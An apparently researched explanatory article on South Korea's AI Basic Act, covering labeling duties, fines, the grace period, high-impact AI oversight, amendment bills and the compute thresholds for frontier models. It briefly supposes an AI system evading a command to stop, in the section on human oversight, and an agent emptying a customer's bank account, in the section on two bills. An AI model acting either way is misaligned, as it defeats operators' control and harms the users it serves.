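The dollar figures come from the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. The representative submits the safety results required for high-performance AI, asks the ministry to confirm whether a product is high-impact, and supports the company's measures for high-impact AI. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) lists no tasks for the representative involving notices or labels, though these are the duties most foreign companies will have.

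Critics disagree about whether these thresholds are too high or too low. Min argues in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that they exempt all but the largest technology companies. That is true of the first threshold, but a company needs to meet only one, and many medium-sized software firms earn $6.6 million from AI.

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, from the US technology policy think tank ITIF, objects to singling out foreign firms and argues that risk should trigger oversight, wherever a company is based. But the representative rule doesn't impose stricter safety standards on foreign firms. It gives Korean officials someone to contact at a company with no office in the country, which they don't need for a domestic firm like Naver. Japan's AI Promotion Act has no such rule.

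### Notices, labels and realistic fakes

Article 31 contains three transparency duties. The first is to tell users in advance that a product or service runs on generative or high-impact AI. A company can do this in its terms of service, in a manual, on the screen or, for an offline service, on a sign. Park questions whether a line in the terms of service meets the Act's requirement to "notify the user in advance". Few people read the terms, so a company can meet the ministry's standard without most of its users learning that the product uses AI.

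The second duty is to label what generative AI produces. The third is stricter and applies to sound, images and video that people would find hard to distinguish from the real thing. The company must mark these so that users can clearly recognize them as AI-generated, taking into account the main users' age, physical abilities and social circumstances. The third duty doesn't cover text, so even a convincing fabricated news article needs only the ordinary label.

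The ministry's transparency guidelines make a further distinction between output that stays inside a service and output that a user downloads or shares.

| Type of output | Inside the service | After download or sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generated content | A logo or notice in the interface can be enough | A label people can see or hear, or an invisible mark plus at least one text or voice notice |
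| Realistic fakes | A notice users can clearly recognize | A label people can see or hear; on video it must stay for the whole playback |
| Realistic fakes in artistic or creative works | A notice that doesn't spoil the work | The label may appear at a different time from the main content, or be non-visible |

An invisible watermark or metadata (information stored in the file) is therefore enough for a downloaded cartoon if the service tells the user about it at least once, but it isn't enough for a lifelike photograph of a politician. According to Park, the chair of the National Assembly's science committee insisted on this notice. Park sees little point in telling people something they already know, but the notice does tell them that the file carries a hidden mark.

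The guidelines describe how particular services can give notice. A chatbot can show a logo or an opening message, and a game can put the information in a character's name. A voice assistant doesn't have to repeat the notice with every answer. A program that helps draft documents needs a logo and an initial notice, but not a label on each paragraph. For text that leaves the service, the guidelines describe labels in a file's header or metadata, or in the comments of computer code, so a paragraph that someone copies from a chatbot into an email may well carry no label.

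A company can omit some or all of the notices and labels if the use of AI is already obvious, for example from the product's name, or if it uses the AI only for its own internal business.

### An example: an image app

Suppose a startup in Seoul sells an app that turns written descriptions into pictures. It doesn't have its own model, so it pays an American lab for access to one. A café owner uses the app to make two pictures for social media, one of a cartoon cat drinking coffee and one of a famous actor apparently sitting in the café.

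1. **The laboratory is the developer.** The Act covers it because its model serves users in Korea, and it needs a representative if it has no office there and meets one of the thresholds. According to Park, the ministry's rules put notices and labels on the deployer. Shin & Kim also writes that these duties fall on whoever finally delivers the service to users, although its film example puts the developer under them as well. The laboratory would be wise to settle the question in its contract with the startup.
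2. **The startup is the deployer.** Before the café owner makes anything, the app has to disclose that it runs on generative AI, unless its name already makes this obvious. While the pictures stay in the app, a logo or notice on the screen can be enough. When the café owner downloads the cat, the startup can use an invisible watermark and a short message. The actor's picture needs a visible label on the image itself.
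3. **The café owner is a user.** The Act doesn't require the café owner to keep the label, or to tell customers that the actor was never there.
4. **The social network only distributes the picture.** It has no labeling duty for it under the Act.

The startup also needs a way to tell realistic pictures from obvious cartoons, which is not always easy to automate. Visibly labeling everything is simplest, but paying customers may dislike the labels and move to an app that doesn't comply with the law.

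The larger weakness is in the third step, because the café owner can crop out the label in a few seconds and the people most likely to be deceived see only the cropped version. Shin & Kim confirms that the Act currently provides no legal basis for penalizing people who remove a mark while distributing the content if they are not developers or deployers. Other laws may apply, for example if the picture defames the actor. A separate bill would require people who publish advertisements to label AI-generated content, which would cover the café owner if the post counted as advertising.

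### Orders, fines and an odd order of severity

MSIT enforces the Act. When it suspects a violation, Article 40 lets it demand data, investigate and inspect a company's premises. If it confirms the violation, it can order the company to correct the problem or suspend the conduct. Japan's AI Promotion Act does not contain these powers.

The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. According to the law firm Cooley, a company can be fined for failing to give users advance notice, failing to appoint a required representative, disobeying a corrective order or refusing an inspection. A missing label is not on that list, and the ministry can impose a fine for one only if the company disobeys an order to correct it.

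In the example, the startup could therefore be fined immediately for leaving a sentence out of its terms of service, but not for letting people download unlabeled fakes of real actors, which is surely more serious.

The maximum fine under the AI Basic Act, 30 million won, is also very small. The privacy commission's 2021 penalty for Scatter Lab, a startup, was more than three times as large. For a foreign company that just meets the threshold of 1 trillion won in annual revenue, the maximum fine is 0.003% of that revenue. An order to suspend a service is a stronger threat because it would cost most companies far more than the fine. But the listed penalty for defying that order is the same fine of up to 30 million won.

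The Act's harshest penalty is up to three years in prison. It applies not to AI companies but to people who leak a business's confidential information that they obtained through their duties under the Act (Article 42).

### The grace period

The ministry is not yet using most of these powers. Shortly before the Act came into force, it announced a grace period of at least one year, but summaries differ on what this suspends. Cooley mentions only fines. Both Park and Shin & Kim, who cite the ministry's press releases, report that it also covers investigations, and Shin & Kim adds corrective orders. The International Trade Administration describes both investigations and fines as generally deferred.

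During the grace period, the ministry may still investigate cases of serious harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations. The grace period lasts at least one year, until 22 January 2027 at the earliest. The ministry is free to extend it, but there is no known extension as of early December 2026.

The Act's duties still apply during the grace period, but for now most of them effectively carry no sanction. A company that fails to label its output today is breaking the law, but it faces no practical consequence from the ministry except in cases of severe harm.

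The grace period was a compromise. In April 2025, lawmakers led by Hwang Jung-a proposed delaying the Act's regulatory provisions for three years, but the bill failed to win support in committee. The National Human Rights Commission had urged caution about any postponement. The grace period gave companies more time to prepare without asking lawmakers to change the Act's start date. A year seems reasonable, particularly since the ministry published its final guidelines only when the Act took effect. A longer extension would be harder to justify, because companies learn what a rule means partly from seeing how officials enforce it.

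### The first year in practice

The ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries by late September 2026, and 212 of them (46%) were about transparency, according to the Electronic Times (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'*. The newspaper reported that eight months after the Act took effect, companies were still confused about labels and what counts as high-impact AI, despite the detailed guidelines. The ministry is revising its high-impact guidelines and aims to finish in January 2027 (Seoul Shinmun, 2026).

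The help desk queries show which rules companies find difficult, but not how many companies comply, because those that have never heard of the Act or have decided to ignore it don't call. A December 2025 report by Startup Alliance, a Korean support organization for startups, described AI startups as poorly informed and unprepared. The report is a useful warning, but it is weak evidence of how startups behave now because it predates the Act's entry into force.

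It is unclear whether the ministry has opened any investigation under the exception for serious harm or ordered any company to change its service. With routine investigations suspended, the ministry has few ways to check whether companies are adding the labels. It could cheaply download pictures from the 50 most popular image apps and count how many are labeled, without investigating any company. Publishing the totals without naming companies would be consistent with the grace period and would give lawmakers more reliable evidence than anecdotes.

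### Bills to relax or divide the labeling duty

Lawmakers began trying to change the Act almost immediately. They introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*. Two of the bills would change the labeling rules:

- **Fewer labels.** A bill from Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party and 16 other lawmakers would exempt simple editing help, such as color correction or generating a background.
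- **Divided labels.** A bill from Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party would make developers responsible for machine-readable marks and deployers responsible for labels that people can recognize.

Exempting color correction makes sense because small color changes rarely deceive anyone, but replacing a background can. If AI replaces the office behind a politician with a riot, a real photograph becomes a serious fake even though the politician's face is untouched. The exemption would work better if it depended on whether the edit changes what the picture appears to show.

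Ahn's bill would resolve the uncertainty in the image app example. The laboratory would build an invisible mark into every picture its model produced, and the startup would add the visible label. The laboratory is better placed to add the invisible mark because it controls the model, and one reliable mark would cover every app built on that model. The EU divides the work similarly. A visible label would still be easy to crop out, but the invisible mark might survive, and a social network could check for it if the industry agreed on a common technical standard.

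Another bill would require companies to set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do and to manage the risks of connecting them to outside systems. This would turn a voluntary item in the national ethics principles into law. As of 7 August, seven of the nine bills were with the science committee and two were open for public comment.

The amendments that have passed mostly concern promotion and support. Changes that took effect on 21 July 2026 include a requirement for public institutions to consider AI products first when making purchases, and help for groups at a disadvantage in using AI (Edaily, 2026). The ministry proposed including farm workers and women returning from career breaks among those groups, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared*. An amendment that passed in October requires training data built through government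 projects to be available on AI Hub, a public site (Newspim, 2026). This could help small developers, but it doesn't clarify the labeling rules.

### Amend first, legislate later

On 6 November 2026, the National AI Strategy Committee adopted a framework for all future AI legislation. Under the framework, ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or another existing law, or revise the rules issued under it, before they propose a new statute. When regulating companies, ministries should focus on clarifying existing standards instead of adding duties. The committee's vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, said the aim is consistent legislation that businesses can predict and the public can trust, according to the Electronic Times.

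The committee was responding to a sharp rise in AI bills. According to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선*, lawmakers had introduced 477 bills that mentioned AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the four years of the previous National Assembly. Even a large company would struggle to follow that many proposals.

There are exceptions. The committee wants ministries to consider a separate law for defense and national security first, since the AI Basic Act doesn't cover them. The committee also left open the possibility of a separate law on AI data centers. The government will legislate quickly if the misuse of AI poses a real danger to people's lives, physical safety or basic rights and existing laws can't deal with it.

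The last exception applies only once the danger has become real. The framework is also mainly a guide for ministries, so individual lawmakers can presumably keep introducing their own bills.

### Toothless, burdensome or both

Min calls the Act "largely an empty shell" because the fines are tiny, the grace period suspends even those, and the ministry declined to use its power to add new fields to the list of high-impact AI. Min concludes that only Korea's privacy law has strong enforcement. The article was written at the time of the September 2025 draft decree and describes a grace period of several years, which is longer than the ministry has announced so far. The rest of the argument has held up well, since nothing in the Act's first year suggests that a company would fear the penalty.

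Korean civic groups also object to the Act's substance. It doesn't ban any use of AI, whereas the EU bans several. In January 2026, four organizations said the Act ignored citizens' safety and human rights.

ITIF, which also wrote about the draft, considers the Act too burdensome. It argues that the definition of an AI system is broad enough to include ordinary statistical software, that the ministry's inspection powers threaten business secrets, and that the rules reward paperwork over results. Its main complaint about transparency is that labels are easy to remove and may do harm, because people who get used to seeing them on AI content may assume that an unlabeled picture is real. ITIF would replace the labeling mandate with voluntary technical standards for tracing where content comes from, and with laws against specific harms such as deepfake harassment. CCIA (2025), a trade group for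 technology companies, also raised "serious concerns" about the transparency rules in the draft decree.

The complaint about definitions is the weakest of these, since the duties apply to only three kinds of AI. The objection to inspections is also less persuasive than it sounds. Japan's experience with voluntary requests shows the drawback of leaving officials unable to require an answer, and under the Korean Act, anyone who leaks a company's secrets can face prison. ITIF's criticism of labels is stronger. Labels won't stop a determined fraudster, who can crop the picture or use an open-weight model at home. But a lot of deception is casual, and labels that survive most of the time would still help many people, though the evidence so far does not show how often they survive.

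The two criticisms are largely compatible, because a careful startup pays for lawyers, new screens and watermarking software, while a careless competitor saves that money and risks a fine of about $20,000 at some point after January 2027. The burden therefore falls on the companies that least need regulating. ITIF recommended higher penalties for systemic or repeated violations, along with a grace period and lighter treatment of first mistakes. Korea has provided the grace period but not the higher penalties.

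## Korea's duties for high-impact AI

The AI Basic Act's longest list of duties concerns high-impact AI, meaning AI in certain fields that may seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. These duties are the closest Korean law comes to requiring AI to be human-centered. A company that supplies high-impact AI must manage the risks, explain the results, protect users, let people oversee the system and keep records of these measures.

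It is harder to tell when the duties apply, and each company first decides whether they cover its own product. A bank that rejects loan applicants using software it wrote itself may argue that it has no duties under the Act.

### Ten fields and a second test

The Act lists ten fields:

- energy supply
- production of drinking water
- health care services
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
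- analysis of biometric data for criminal investigations and arrests
- decisions with a major effect on a person's rights, such as hiring and loan screening
- transport vehicles, facilities and systems
- decisions by public bodies that are needed to provide public services
- assessment of children from kindergarten to secondary school

A system in one of these fields is high-impact only if it is also likely to have a significant impact on people or pose risks to them, according to *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee. Andrew Eichen, writing for the privacy association IAPP, notes that the statute's wording seems to cover all AI in the listed fields, and that the ministry introduced the two-step test in its guidelines. A chatbot that tells patients when a clinic opens would pass the first step but presumably fail the second.

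The second step varies by field. For medical devices, it depends on how the Digital Medical Products Act classifies the device. For decisions about individuals, the company considers whether life or safety is at stake, whether the decision greatly changes the person's rights, and whether they could recover from the harm.

In many fields, whether a system is high-impact also depends on who actually makes the decision. A system generally isn't high-impact if a person with proper authority reviews its output and makes the final decision, but it is more likely to be if that review is only a formality.

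This gives companies a good reason to put people in charge. But a company that avoids the high-impact label by doing so also avoids the duty to keep five years of records, which might have shown whether its reviewers ever disagreed with the AI. According to Eichen, the company must still document its assessment before launch, but that document would not show how staff later carried out the planned review.

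### Asking the ministry for a ruling

A company that is unsure whether its system is high-impact should first work through the science ministry's guideline on the subject. It may then ask the ministry to confirm the system's status. A company that already considers its system high-impact can start carrying out the duties without asking.

The ministry's answer is administrative guidance and doesn't bind a court. In its advice on this procedure, the ministry's guideline on the duties of high-impact AI companies, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인* (2026), gives no time limit for an answer, so a company with a launch date would be wise to ask early.

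An answer may also become outdated. On 29 January 2026, the ministry revised its guideline on what counts as high-impact AI, a week after releasing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples*. The ministry is now revising it again.

The larger problem is that companies hoping to stay outside the rules have little reason to ask whether the rules apply to them, so the procedure mostly helps careful companies that want to know.

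### Splitting the work between developer and deployer

Article 34 of the Act sets out five duties, and the National AI Strategy Committee can add more. The ministry's guideline divides the work as follows:

| Duty | AI developer | AI deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management plan | Deal with risks from design, data, training and testing; give deployers the relevant information | Deal with risks from actual use, including breakdowns and misuse; learn from accidents and complaints |
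| Explanation of results | Document how the system works, its limits and its training data | Give users a way to request and receive an explanation |
| User protection plan | Collect data lawfully; defend the system against attacks; test it | Test it in its real setting; monitor it; handle complaints and plan for compensation |
| Human oversight | Define when people should intervene and build the means to do so | Give staff the authority and tools to pause or correct the system |
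| Documentation | Record these measures and keep the evidence for five years | The same |

Under the Enforcement Decree, a deployer counts as having carried out the first three duties if the developer has already done so and the deployer makes no major change to the system. The deployer must still handle human oversight and documentation itself.

If the deployer does make a major change, it becomes a developer. The ministry considers it a major change to build a general-purpose model into a high-impact system. Suppose a software firm uses an American laboratory's language model in a system that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first. The firm, not the laboratory, would be the developer of that high-impact system.

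This makes sense, because the laboratory may not know that anyone is using its model in a hospital. But the firm has to assess and explain a model it didn't train. The decree lets a deployer ask a developer for the material it needs, but the developer only has to "endeavor" to cooperate. For open-source models, the ministry suggests focusing on testing inputs and outputs and relying on whatever documents the original developer published.

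### What each duty involves

**The risk management plan** covers the system's whole life. The company identifies risks, judges how serious they are, deals with them and checks whether the measures worked. The people responsible should be as independent as possible from the development team, although a small company can give the job to existing staff.

The ministry offers a template for scoring risks. A company rates severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and adds the two numbers. A total of 9 or 10 is critical, while 5 or 6 is low. In a worked example about a fictional hiring system, large-scale structural discrimination has a severity of 5, and a problem with no history has a likelihood of 1. The total is

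5 + 1 = 6,

so a new system that might discriminate on a large scale can count as low-risk until it does so. Companies can set their own scales and needn't use the template at all. Still, many will probably copy it, and the ministry could fix the flaw by ruling that the gravest outcomes never count as low-risk.

**The explanation** should cover the final result, the main criteria behind it and an overview of the training data, as far as technically feasible. The ministry accepts a general description of the system for minor outputs but wants more detail about results that materially affect a user's rights. In its medical example, a company explains that its software found an unusual shadow on a chest X-ray that resembles patterns in images from confirmed cancer patients. The company also warns that the software may be less accurate for rare diseases.

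The developer decides which details about the training data to pass on. In the fictional hiring system, 65% of the data comes from men and 35% from women. A woman the system rejected would want to know these percentages, but the developer could keep them in its internal files.

**The user protection plan** ranges from lawful data collection to compensation. The ministry also wants it to take into account people who are at risk but aren't users. For example, an accident at a nuclear plant that AI helps run would mostly harm the public. The advice is sensible but hard to enforce because, as the ministry acknowledges, it goes beyond the legal meaning of "user".

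For **documentation**, the company brings the other measures together in what the ministry calls a safety and trust document. It should show this document to the ministry or users on request, leaving out trade secrets. It must also publish the main points of its first three plans, for example on its website, along with the name and contact details of the person who oversees the system.

The ministry is less demanding about bias. It compared the legal duties with 69 checks in an existing guide to trustworthy AI, and marked as unrelated every check in the sections on removing bias from data, models and source code. It says these checks are important but too specific to be legal duties. This is an odd choice for a law that covers hiring and lending, where bias is one of the main dangers. However, the fictional hiring company does compare its results for different groups every month.

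Article 35 adds a softer duty for companies, which must "endeavor" to assess how a high-impact product or service will affect fundamental rights before they offer it. They identify the people affected, work out which constitutional rights are involved, judge the likely harm and record how they will reduce that harm. According to Eichen, they can reuse a comparable assessment, such as one they made under the EU's AI Act.

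A company that makes no serious attempt at an impact assessment would be hard to punish, but it may lose business. According to the ministry's guideline on impact assessments, *인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인* (2026), public bodies must give priority consideration to products that have undergone one. This preference could matter more than the duty itself to a company that sells software to schools or city governments.

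### Who can stop the system

The Act requires "human management and supervision" of high-impact AI but doesn't define it. The details are in a non-binding ministry notice. Under the notice, a company should decide when people can intervene and provide a way to stop or change the system immediately, such as an emergency stop. Once the system is running, the company should inspect it regularly for errors and declining performance, and train people to understand its limits.

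The company chooses who intervenes, and it can choose an existing employee who has other work and needn't be an AI safety specialist. The ministry cares that this person has clear authority to act at once and clear criteria for doing so. Nobody has to watch the system around the clock, and the amount of supervision depends on the risk.

The developer should design the system so that staff can recognize abnormal results, for instance through an automatic alert when the system crosses a set limit. The deployer should have tools to check logs, review how the system reached its result and compare inputs with outputs. It should also be able to pause or restart the system or switch off individual functions. The ministry's sample triggers include a confidence score of 85% where the company requires 95%, and any financial transaction of 1 billion won (about $660,000) or more, which a person would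 have to approve first.

This is much more useful to an engineer than the 2020 ethics standards were. But the ministry's own hiring example seems to involve little human oversight, even though its completed self-check has a "yes" beside every question. The fictional system reviews applications, conducts interviews and makes the final hiring decision automatically. If its confidence in a result is 0.62 and the threshold is 0.80, the listed "method of intervention" is to display a low-confidence warning with the score, and nobody has to reconsider the applicant. The company's user guide forbids using the AI's result as the sole reason for a rejection, which is hard to reconcile with a system that makes the decision itself.

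The self-check also barely covers loss of control. It includes questions about whether people can stop the system and recover from a problem, but none about whether the system might evade a command to stop. The government raised that danger in its national ethics principles seven months later. The omission might matter for an agent running part of a power grid, though it hardly matters for a program that scores loan applications.

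### The bank that provides loans, not AI

On 16 November 2026, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, told a legal forum in Seoul that some companies cannot even tell whether the Act covers them. ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026) reports Kang's main example, a financial company that screens loan applications with AI it developed itself. A bank in that position could argue as follows:

1. A developer is a company that develops AI and provides it. The bank developed a model but provides it to nobody.
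2. A deployer offers AI products or services using AI from a developer. The bank didn't get its model from a developer, and what it offers customers is a loan.
3. The bank is therefore neither a developer nor a deployer, and it doesn't have to tell applicants that AI assessed them.

Kang wasn't endorsing this argument. The point was that lawmakers or the ministry should clarify the definitions so that no bank can use it.

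There are good reasons to think a bank can't escape the duty to give notice by writing its own software. Loan screening is one of the few uses the Act mentions by name, and lawmakers would hardly have listed it if they meant to exempt such banks. Eichen also reads the ministry's guidance as excluding internal use only for experiments, testing or reference. In Eichen's view, the duty appears to apply when a company uses a high-impact system to provide a service, even if the customer never interacts with the AI. On that reading, the bank has to notify its applicants.

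But the argument isn't absurd, since it relies on the word "provide" in the statute, and a court needn't follow the ministry's guidelines. A bank that buys its screening system might have a similar argument. If the ministry treated the bank as only a user, like the employer that buys a hiring tool, the seller would have to notify the bank, which already knows it bought an AI system, and nobody would have to notify the applicant.

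Kang stressed that applicants need to know about the AI before they can challenge a result or seek redress. Other laws do give them some rights. Korea's credit information law lets them request an explanation of an automated credit assessment and object to it. According to the law firm Hwawoo, the privacy law has also, since March 2024, let people refuse a fully automated decision that greatly affects their rights or duties, or ask for an explanation of it. But applicants are unlikely to use these rights if they think a loan officer read their application.

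### An employee signs off

Suppose the bank's model scores an applicant just below the cutoff, and an employee looks at the score and clicks "reject". The employee has formally made the final decision. According to Kang, the bank would still have to examine how much the score influenced the outcome, and the criteria for doing so need to be clearer.

The system probably isn't high-impact under the ministry's test if the employee reads the file, asks for a missing pay slip and has the authority to approve the loan despite the score, but it probably is if the employee handles hundreds of cases a day and always follows the score. The bank could look at how long each review takes and how often staff go against the score. A reviewer who has never disagreed with the model is probably not reviewing much, but neither figure would be conclusive, since staff may agree with a good model most of the time.

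The employee's click may also matter under privacy law, which gives people the right to refuse a decision only if it is fully automated. If the bank can present a quick click as real review, the applicant could lose protection under both laws without benefiting from the employee's involvement.

The ministry has a better model in one of its sample texts for companies. When a decision, such as a loan refusal, could seriously affect someone, the system suspends it and queues it for a senior reviewer. A human expert must then approve the final decision. That would help only if the reviewer had enough time for each case.

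Kang listed other uses that are difficult to classify, including setting insurance premiums, automated investing and personnel decisions after hiring. Kang wanted the government to make it predictable which uses count as high-impact, not to label them all that way. Some companies are considering a separate "medium-risk" group for services that might harm consumers without meeting the legal definition. This is a sensible precaution, but customers can't rely on it because each company decides which services belong in the group and what to do about them.

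### Agents, liability and redress

At the same forum, Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service, which advises Korea's parliament, discussed AI agents and robots. An agent may take many steps in a short time, so after an accident it can be hard to find out which step went wrong. Jeong wants the Act to distinguish the roles of the companies involved, and wants those companies to keep records that an investigator could use to reconstruct events.

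Human oversight is also difficult to time. Checking an agent's work only at the end may be too late to prevent damage, but if a person has to approve every step, there is little point in using an agent. Jeong suggests separating the tasks that need approval in advance from those the agent can handle alone. The ministry's rule about large financial transactions is a simple version of this, although it is only an example in a template.

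Jeong also found that the Act doesn't do enough to divide liability between developers and the companies that deploy their systems. A model may work properly when the developer supplies it but become faulty after further training or an update. If the deployer did the training, the developer will naturally blame the deployer, who may reply that the original model was fragile. The Act's division of duties helps a court judge what each company should have done, but it doesn't determine which one is liable.

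The notice asks companies to plan for compensating victims, but Jeong considers the Act's treatment of redress and damages inadequate and wants lawmakers to discuss how the Act should connect with existing liability rules and insurance. APC (2025), a network of civil society groups, likewise lists weak rights and remedies for affected people among the main issues in the debate over the Act. To get compensation, a rejected applicant would have to find out that AI was involved, identify the company at fault and prove a loss, mostly from records the companies hold.

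Jeong concluded that before adding new rules, Korean lawmakers should assess whether a rule would reduce the risk and what it would cost companies and society. This is reasonable for a rule requiring approval of an agent's every step, which could be expensive. The case for waiting is weaker for a rule requiring basic records of what an agent did, because without them nobody can measure the problem.

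### Two bills

Two of the amendment bills that 안 lists from the summer of 2026 address parts of these problems.

One bill, proposed on 25 June by Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and 11 other lawmakers, would require companies to limit in advance what their AI agents may do. It would fill a gap, because the human oversight duty applies only to high-impact AI. An agent that empties a customer's bank account while shopping is probably outside the ten high-impact fields. The bill would do less to help the customer afterwards, since it does not mention liability or compensation.

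The other bill, from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and 10 others, would extend the high-impact category to AI that significantly affects job placement, the allocation of work or personnel management. It would also cover people who provide labor without being regular employees. The Act currently names hiring, but it is unclear whether it covers software that assigns workers' shifts after they are hired. The bill would resolve this, but it would help workers less if the ministry continued to treat the employer only as a user, because the duties would then fall on the software's supplier.

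### What the ministry and industry say

The ministry's main response to complaints about vague rules is the guideline revision due in January 2027. On the day of the forum, ZDNet Korea also reported that the government would amend the Act to support companies' innovation. This aim differs from closing the gaps that Kang and Jeong described, though clearer definitions would help with both.

The ministry's guideline tells companies worried about paperwork that they can reuse existing documents, combine jobs and leave out trade secrets. These concessions are fair, but with routine enforcement suspended, the ministry has few opportunities to learn whether companies are using them well or just filling in forms.

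Industry groups mostly want more precise rules. In 2025 CCIA asked the ministry to separate the duties of developers and deployers more clearly, and the ministry's guideline now does much of this. In December 2025 the Business Software Alliance again asked for more detail so that companies could comply predictably, which would help small firms most.

Critics who want stronger protection also object to the vagueness. Korea's human rights commission warned that unclear wording in the decree would probably create gaps and loopholes, as Seungmin Helen Lee (2026) reports in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Lee recommends that the ministry define high-impact AI case by case with the authorities responsible for each sector. Financial regulators, for example, are well placed to judge whether software that sets insurance premiums belongs in the same category as software that refuses loans.

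## Korea's safety duties for the largest models

High-impact AI can be a small program, such as one that scores loan applications. Article 32 of the AI Basic Act deals with high-performance AI, which takes an enormous amount of computation to train. It is the part of Korean law aimed most directly at frontier models, and it gives their developers three jobs:

1. Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life cycle.
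2. Run a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents.
3. Submit the results to the science minister, who heads MSIT.

In January 2026 the government believed that no model in the world met the conditions, so Article 32 may not have bound anyone yet.

The Act and the Enforcement Decree are in force, but MSIT has been slow to finalize the notice on how developers should carry out these duties. Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines under the Framework Act* (2025) dates the first drafts to September 2025. The ministry was still taking comments on a new draft in August 2026, and no final version is known as of early December. For now, much of the detail comes from safety guidelines that the ministry released on the day the Act took effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines* describes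 them as a reference to help companies comply.

### Three conditions, not one

Summaries of the law often mention only the compute threshold. Cooley, for example, writes that AI trained with at least 10^26 FLOP counts as high-performance. But two further conditions apply:

- **Compute.** Training used at least 10^26 operations in total.
- **Technology.** The AI uses state-of-the-art technology.
- **Risk.** It could have a widespread and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety and fundamental rights.

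Eichen writes in *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that a model must meet all three. The software industry group BSA (2026) reads the rule the same way in its comments on the August draft.

Some of the confusion may come from earlier drafts. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes the September 2025 version as covering systems above 10^26 FLOP "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk". Under that wording, a system could have been covered because of its risk, even below the compute threshold. Eichen and BSA wrote later, so their accounts are better evidence of the current rule, although BSA mistakenly writes at one point as if passing the compute threshold were enough.

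The extra conditions let developers argue that the safety duties don't apply to their models. A company that trained a weather model with 2 × 10^26 operations could say that the model poses no serious risk. A developer could also say that its two-year-old chatbot is no longer state of the art, even though the chatbot hasn't become any safer.

### A total, not a speed

Eichen, Min and Lee all give the threshold as 10^26 operations per second, and Lee adds a footnote defining the unit that way. This is a mistake, probably from confusing FLOPs, a number of operations, with FLOPS, a unit of speed. The threshold is the total number of operations used in training. A threshold of 10^26 operations per second would be absurd, because reaching it would take 100 million supercomputers, each performing 10^18 operations per second.

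If a laboratory trains a model on 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the chips together perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second and reach a total of 10^26 after about 145 days. With half as many chips, the training would take about 290 days but use the same number of operations, so the model would be just as close to the legal threshold.

The rule of thumb of 6 × parameters × training tokens gives an estimate of the total. Some models use only part of their parameters to process each token, and the formula counts only these active parameters. For a model with 200 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, the result is

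6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25.

That is a very large model, but it reaches only 36% of Korea's threshold and has no duties under Article 32. With the same 30 trillion tokens, the threshold falls at

10^26 ÷ (6 × 3 × 10^13) ≈ 5.56 × 10^11,

or about 556 billion active parameters. Alternatively, the developer could keep the model at 200 billion parameters and train it on about 83 trillion tokens. KT's certified Mideum K 2.5 Pro, with 32 billion parameters, would need more than 500 trillion.

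The formula covers ordinary training on text. Developers then usually fine-tune the model and may use reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and learns from the results. According to BSA, the August draft would count all computation related to training, including fine-tuning and data preparation. The 200-billion-parameter model would therefore cross the threshold if later stages of training added 6.4 × 10^25 operations.

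The draft also lets a developer leave out computation that did not substantially contribute to better performance, but it does not define "substantially". A developer that had used 1.1 × 10^26 operations could get under the threshold by excluding a tenth of them as failed experiments.

Baker Botts reports that the ministry's 2025 draft guidelines offered three ways to measure compute: a theoretical estimate, a statistical estimate, and a calculation from hardware logs. For a model near the threshold, one method could easily give a figure above it and another a figure below it. Logs seem best when they exist, because an inspector can compare them with the developer's chips and electricity use.

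### When another company changes the model

The duties normally fall on the company that trained the AI, but a company that substantially modifies it can become responsible too. Eichen lists examples of such changes from the ministry's guidelines, including retraining at least a third of the parameters, changing the architecture, and fine-tuning that alters the model's purpose or level of risk.

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, and another company fine-tunes it with 6 × 10^24 more, which brings the total to 1.01 × 10^26. If the other conditions are met, the second company has all the duties under the August draft and the laboratory has none, although the second company did only about 6% of the computation.

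BSA objects that the second company cannot assess training data or design choices it never saw, and wants that company's duties limited to the risks from its own changes. The objection is fair, but this limit would leave nobody responsible for the original 94%. It would be better to require the laboratory to hand over its test results and the model's known limits once another company's changes bring the model under Article 32.

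BSA also wants the duties to apply to models, not to the systems built on them, because one language model may be used in hundreds of chatbots and translation apps. A compute threshold naturally applies to a model, but the danger from an AI agent also depends on its tools and permissions. A developer that offers an agent should therefore have to assess the whole system.

### What the ministry receives, and when

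Developers have to file documents on their risk management and incident response. Eichen describes fairly demanding standards for risk management. A developer looks for errors, bias, security flaws and possible misuse, using research, past incidents and red teaming. It updates its assessments every quarter and reassesses each risk after reducing it. The assessors must come from several disciplines and be independent of the development, business and marketing teams.

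For incidents, the developer sets criteria in advance, watches for early warnings and appoints a dedicated team. The deadlines are as follows:

| Event | What the developer files | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| It determines that its AI meets the conditions | Documents on risk management and incident response | Three months |
| A change raises the risk, or new risks appear | An additional submission | One month |
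| It learns of a safety incident | A first report | 24 hours |
| It has made the first report | An account of its initial response | Seven days |
| It has made the first report | The cause, the damage, follow-up measures and a plan to prevent a repeat | 15 days |

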